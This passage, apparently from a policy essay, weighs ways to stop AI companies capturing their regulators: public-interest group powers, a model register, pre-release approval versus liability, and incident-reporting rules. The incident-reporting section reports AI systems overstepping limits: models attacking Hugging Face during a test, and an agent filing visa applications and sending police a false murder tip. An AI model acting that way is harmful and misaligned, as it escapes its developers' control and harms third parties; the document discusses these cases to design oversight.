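Companies can usually send more people to meetings than the public can. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed correcting this by letting public-interest groups see the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try to capture the groups too, so they wanted groups to compete for the role. A company would then gain little by winning over one group, because a tougher one could replace it.

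California's SB 53 gives such groups none of these powers. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could compare OpenAI's commitments with its published documents, but it had no right to see internal records or take the company to court. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme it could have done both, and a judge could have decided whether OpenAI had broken the law.

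The scheme has drawbacks for AI. Each additional person who sees how a model's safeguards fail might leak that information. Public-interest groups also have their own donors and priorities, and a group worried about human extinction may negotiate away protections that matter more to a group concerned with privacy. A government could instead appoint a public advocate with a security clearance and a duty to argue the public's side. This would be cheaper, but companies would have only one person to win over.

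Outside review can help when an agency has grown too close to its industry, provided that somebody acts on the results. In 2008 a government inspector reported that staff at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling, had taken gifts from oil companies. Two years later the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded, killing eleven workers. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that investigators found falsified safety records and inspectors who had approved reports without proper checks. The Obama administration then abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

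Reviewers can become targets for lobbyists too. A White House office reviews important American regulations before agencies issue them. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, examined ten years of the office's meetings with outsiders and found that about 65 per cent of the participants represented regulated industries and 12 per cent public-interest groups.

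An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, which is useful if the rule protects incumbents. The Civil Aeronautics Board might not have kept new trunk airlines out for forty years if Congress had needed to renew its powers every five years. But if a safety rule has an expiry date, companies that dislike it need only prevent its renewal, and blocking a law is usually easier than passing one. The FDA's fee law has this weakness. The agency could lose reviewers if Congress let the law lapse, so it has reason to reach an agreement with the industry before then. Lawmakers could put expiry dates on licences and exemptions, and schedule reviews for safety rules, which would stay in force unless someone changed them.

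### A register of frontier models

Registration gives a government basic facts before it has to judge whether a model is safe. Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register in July 2023, with a threshold just above the largest model then available. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, sets out what developers would disclose:

- the computation, data and number of parameters (the numbers that training sets) in each model
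- the nature and sources of the training data
- the tests the developer has run
- what it knows about the model's abilities and risks.

The developer could face penalties for fraud or missing information, but it would not have to pass a test. Business customers would have to check that a model was on the register, much as employers check that a new employee can legally work. This requirement would give foreign developers a reason to register and spare the government much of the work of finding offenders.

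A register could make capture harder by giving officials independent facts to weigh against a company's lobbying. The office running it could also be harder to capture because it would approve nothing and so have few favours to give. The register would reveal some cases where a developer had deliberately avoided looking for flaws, since that developer's entry would list hardly any tests.

Hadfield's version would give officials one substantial power, to suspend a model's registration and so stop businesses from using it. She presents this as an emergency switch, but it would also give companies a reason to court the office and officials a way to threaten companies. Because the entries would be confidential, outsiders could not easily tell whether a suspension was fair. Officials could publish each suspension with their reasons and allow appeals, which would address much of this concern without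 revealing trade secrets.

The United States briefly tried something similar. Starting in January 2024, an order from President Biden required some developers to report facts about their models, including safety test results, to the Commerce Department. The department would not say which companies had to report, according to Axios' *Biden administration is officially collecting safety information from some AI model operators* (2024). A later administration rescinded the order, but a register created by Congress would be harder to abolish.

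### An early regulator or a divided industry

Callander, who described regulation as a race between officials' learning and an industry's political power, suggests two ways for the public to win. Legislators could give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes too strong. Or they could shape the industry so that market success does not turn into political power.

An early grant of authority is hard to undo because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, which lets 41 senators protect an agency from a hostile majority. Callander prefers a new agency devoted to AI, and asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. Failing that, Congress could choose an existing agency in advance, so that companies and activists could not seek out the friendliest one. He also says legislators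 should consider whether they want lawyers, economists, social theorists or engineers in charge.

This protection has limits. The bureau's 2025 budget cut passed the Senate by a simple majority because certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule. Courts can also weaken an agency. AI Now Institute explains that since 2024 American judges have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress would therefore need to state plainly which terms the agency may interpret, or companies could win in court what officials had refused them. The 60-vote rule also makes a bad mandate just as hard to change as a good one.

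Callander's other approach would separate the parts of the industry that have money from those that have many employees and a message the public likes. For example, companies that train models might have to stay out of the businesses that use them. Each group would then lack something it needed to dominate politics, and the two might lobby against each other. He hopes competing companies would also reveal what they know about the technology. Amazon's warning about Anthropic's safeguards shows that a company will sometimes report another's weakness.

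This approach is harder now than when Callander wrote in April 2025. AI companies already have money and a very large public following, and breaking them up would require the political strength that he fears governments are losing. Breaking them up would also do little to limit the political influence of wealthy individuals. Some of the largest donors to the 2026 campaign for lighter rules were investors, who could have given the same amounts if the companies they owned had been half the size.

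### Approval before release or liability afterwards

Governments can stop a dangerous product before its release or make the company pay for the harm it causes. The FDA has power over drug companies because they cannot market a medicine without its approval. OpenAI has asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court.

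David Sacks would rather rely on liability. In his September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told the companies to stop pretending they needed an approval process "that supersedes product liability". In November he predicted that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, would push for a federal department that refused to release models until developers had dealt with its concerns about "disinformation" and dissent. He thought this would lead to censorship.

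Both of his objections have some force. An official who can block a release can demand changes that have nothing to do with safety, unless the law limits the grounds for refusal. Approval can also protect companies from lawsuits by people their products harm. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device barred most claims under state law that the device was unsafe. A year later it allowed such claims over a prescription drug. The device statute had a clause overriding state requirements and the drug statute did not, so Congress could prevent this problem for AI by including a sentence in the law that preserves such claims.

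Liability is less vulnerable than approval to some kinds of capture. A company that wants leniency from an approval agency can concentrate on a few officials, but claims over harm come before many judges and juries. The company's best chance is to persuade legislators to limit its liability, as the nuclear industry did in 1957. The White House's March 2026 framework advised Congress to shield developers from liability and to avoid creating a new regulator, according to MacCleery. If Congress followed that advice, neither liability nor approval would do much to restrain developers.

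A limit on liability can be defended as serving the public interest. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)* that America has protected railways, telephone networks and electricity suppliers from most claims over what their customers do. He thinks no AI company could bear the risk of everything businesses might do with its models. But he would hold a developer liable if a model escaped during an internal test and began to defraud people.

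The main objection to liability is that it comes too late for a catastrophe. Suppose a $3 billion safeguard would remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $1 trillion in harm. The safeguard is a bargain for the public, since it prevents an average of $10 billion in harm. But a company worth $200 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it an average of only $2 billion. A purely self-interested company would not buy the safeguard, even if it knew a court would hold it responsible. Compulsory insurance would change this only if somebody could insure a trillion-dollar loss.

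Harm that is hard to trace creates a similar gap. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers do not pay for diffuse damage, such as the destabilising of political institutions, and so have little incentive to prevent it. If only one victim in ten can prove which model caused an injury, the company pays for about a tenth of the harm. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it took reasonable care, but victims still have to prove the cause. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability could discourage open models.

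From 9 December 2026, the EU's product-liability rules will treat standalone software as a product and apply strict liability to it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. She presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, but the EU does not rely on liability alone, because it also has the AI Act.

Approval is better suited to the few harms that nobody could repair or pay for, while liability is better suited to the many that a court can measure. An approval system would still need protection against leniency. If a company can appeal a rejection but nobody can appeal the approval of a dangerous model, officials can avoid lawsuits by approving everything. Letting public-interest groups challenge approvals would correct this but would add delay.

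### A rule on incident reports

Metcalf warned that AI safety rules invite capture. His *AI safety and regulatory capture* reviews several proposals for preventing it and finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. One proposal is to license private regulators. Hadfield and Clark (2023) defended this in *Regulatory Markets*, arguing that governments lack technical knowledge and that self-regulation escapes democratic control. Metcalf's doubts are reasonable, because companies will also try to influence whoever writes the safeguards. But an imperfect safeguard can still be worthwhile if it makes influence more expensive or easier to notice.

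A duty to report incidents is a good test because, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted one. A first draft, modelled loosely on California's, might require any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious incidents involving that model within 15 days of discovering them. The Attorney General could fine the company up to $1 million for each failure, and a state office could revise the rule as the technology changes.

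A company trying to capture a regulator could begin with the definition of a serious incident. SB 53 covers a loss of control that results in death or injury, among other events, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake.

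In August OpenAI itself asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face attack well, but it would probably miss the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October, in which an AI agent filled in American visa applications on a public website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. OpenAI could not have known about those incidents, so its wording is not evidence of bad faith, but it shows how a company can propose a definition that fits its own last accident. Lawmakers could require reports of any unauthorised action that an AI system takes outside its developer's own computers, and ask public-interest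 groups to test the wording against every known incident before lawmakers adopt it.

The threshold could also exempt some systems run by frontier developers. According to Kahn, Anthropic described its system as a "non-frontier research agent". A rule limited to models above 10²⁶ operations might therefore not apply to it, even though Anthropic is one of the world's leading developers. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending the duty to every AI system that a frontier developer runs. Officials could use the register's computation figures to identify those developers, and smaller developers could file a one-page form.

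Enforcement depends on somebody finding the incident. Anthropic apparently discovered these incidents only when it searched old records of its agents' activity, months after they happened. A 15-day limit that starts on discovery gives a company a reason not to look. The rule should require developers to keep such records and search them every month, with outside evaluators checking a sample.

AI regulation could borrow a way to encourage honest reports from aviation. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential accounts of safety problems from pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them to NASA within ten days. An AI version could waive fines for companies that report promptly, while still allowing victims to bring claims against them.

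The fine also has to be large enough. If hiding an incident saves a company $50 million and the company has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine costs it $200,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $250 million to make hiding the incident unprofitable, or $62.5 million if better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 80 per cent. Lawmakers could set the maximum fine as a share of revenue, so that it deterred large companies without ruining small ones.

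Employees are often the best source of evidence that a company has hidden something, and companies can weaken their protection before a law passes. Late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of workers its whistleblower provisions cover, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Whistleblower rules should protect contractors and junior staff too. If the Attorney General does nothing for 90 days after a credible complaint, a public-interest group should be able to sue. The White House's October demand that developers report incidents had no such support. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the account of the demand named neither a way to check compliance nor a penalty.

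A company that loses all these arguments can try again when the office revises the rule. Lawmakers could let the office widen the definition quickly but narrow it only after publishing the new text, naming whoever suggested the change and listing the past incidents that would no longer count. An outside panel could review the rule every two years while it stayed in force. If the rule could never be narrowed, it would eventually produce more reports than the office could read, and a company could bury a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones. The panel should therefore check a sample of the reports itself, then recommend dropping any category from which officials have learned nothing.
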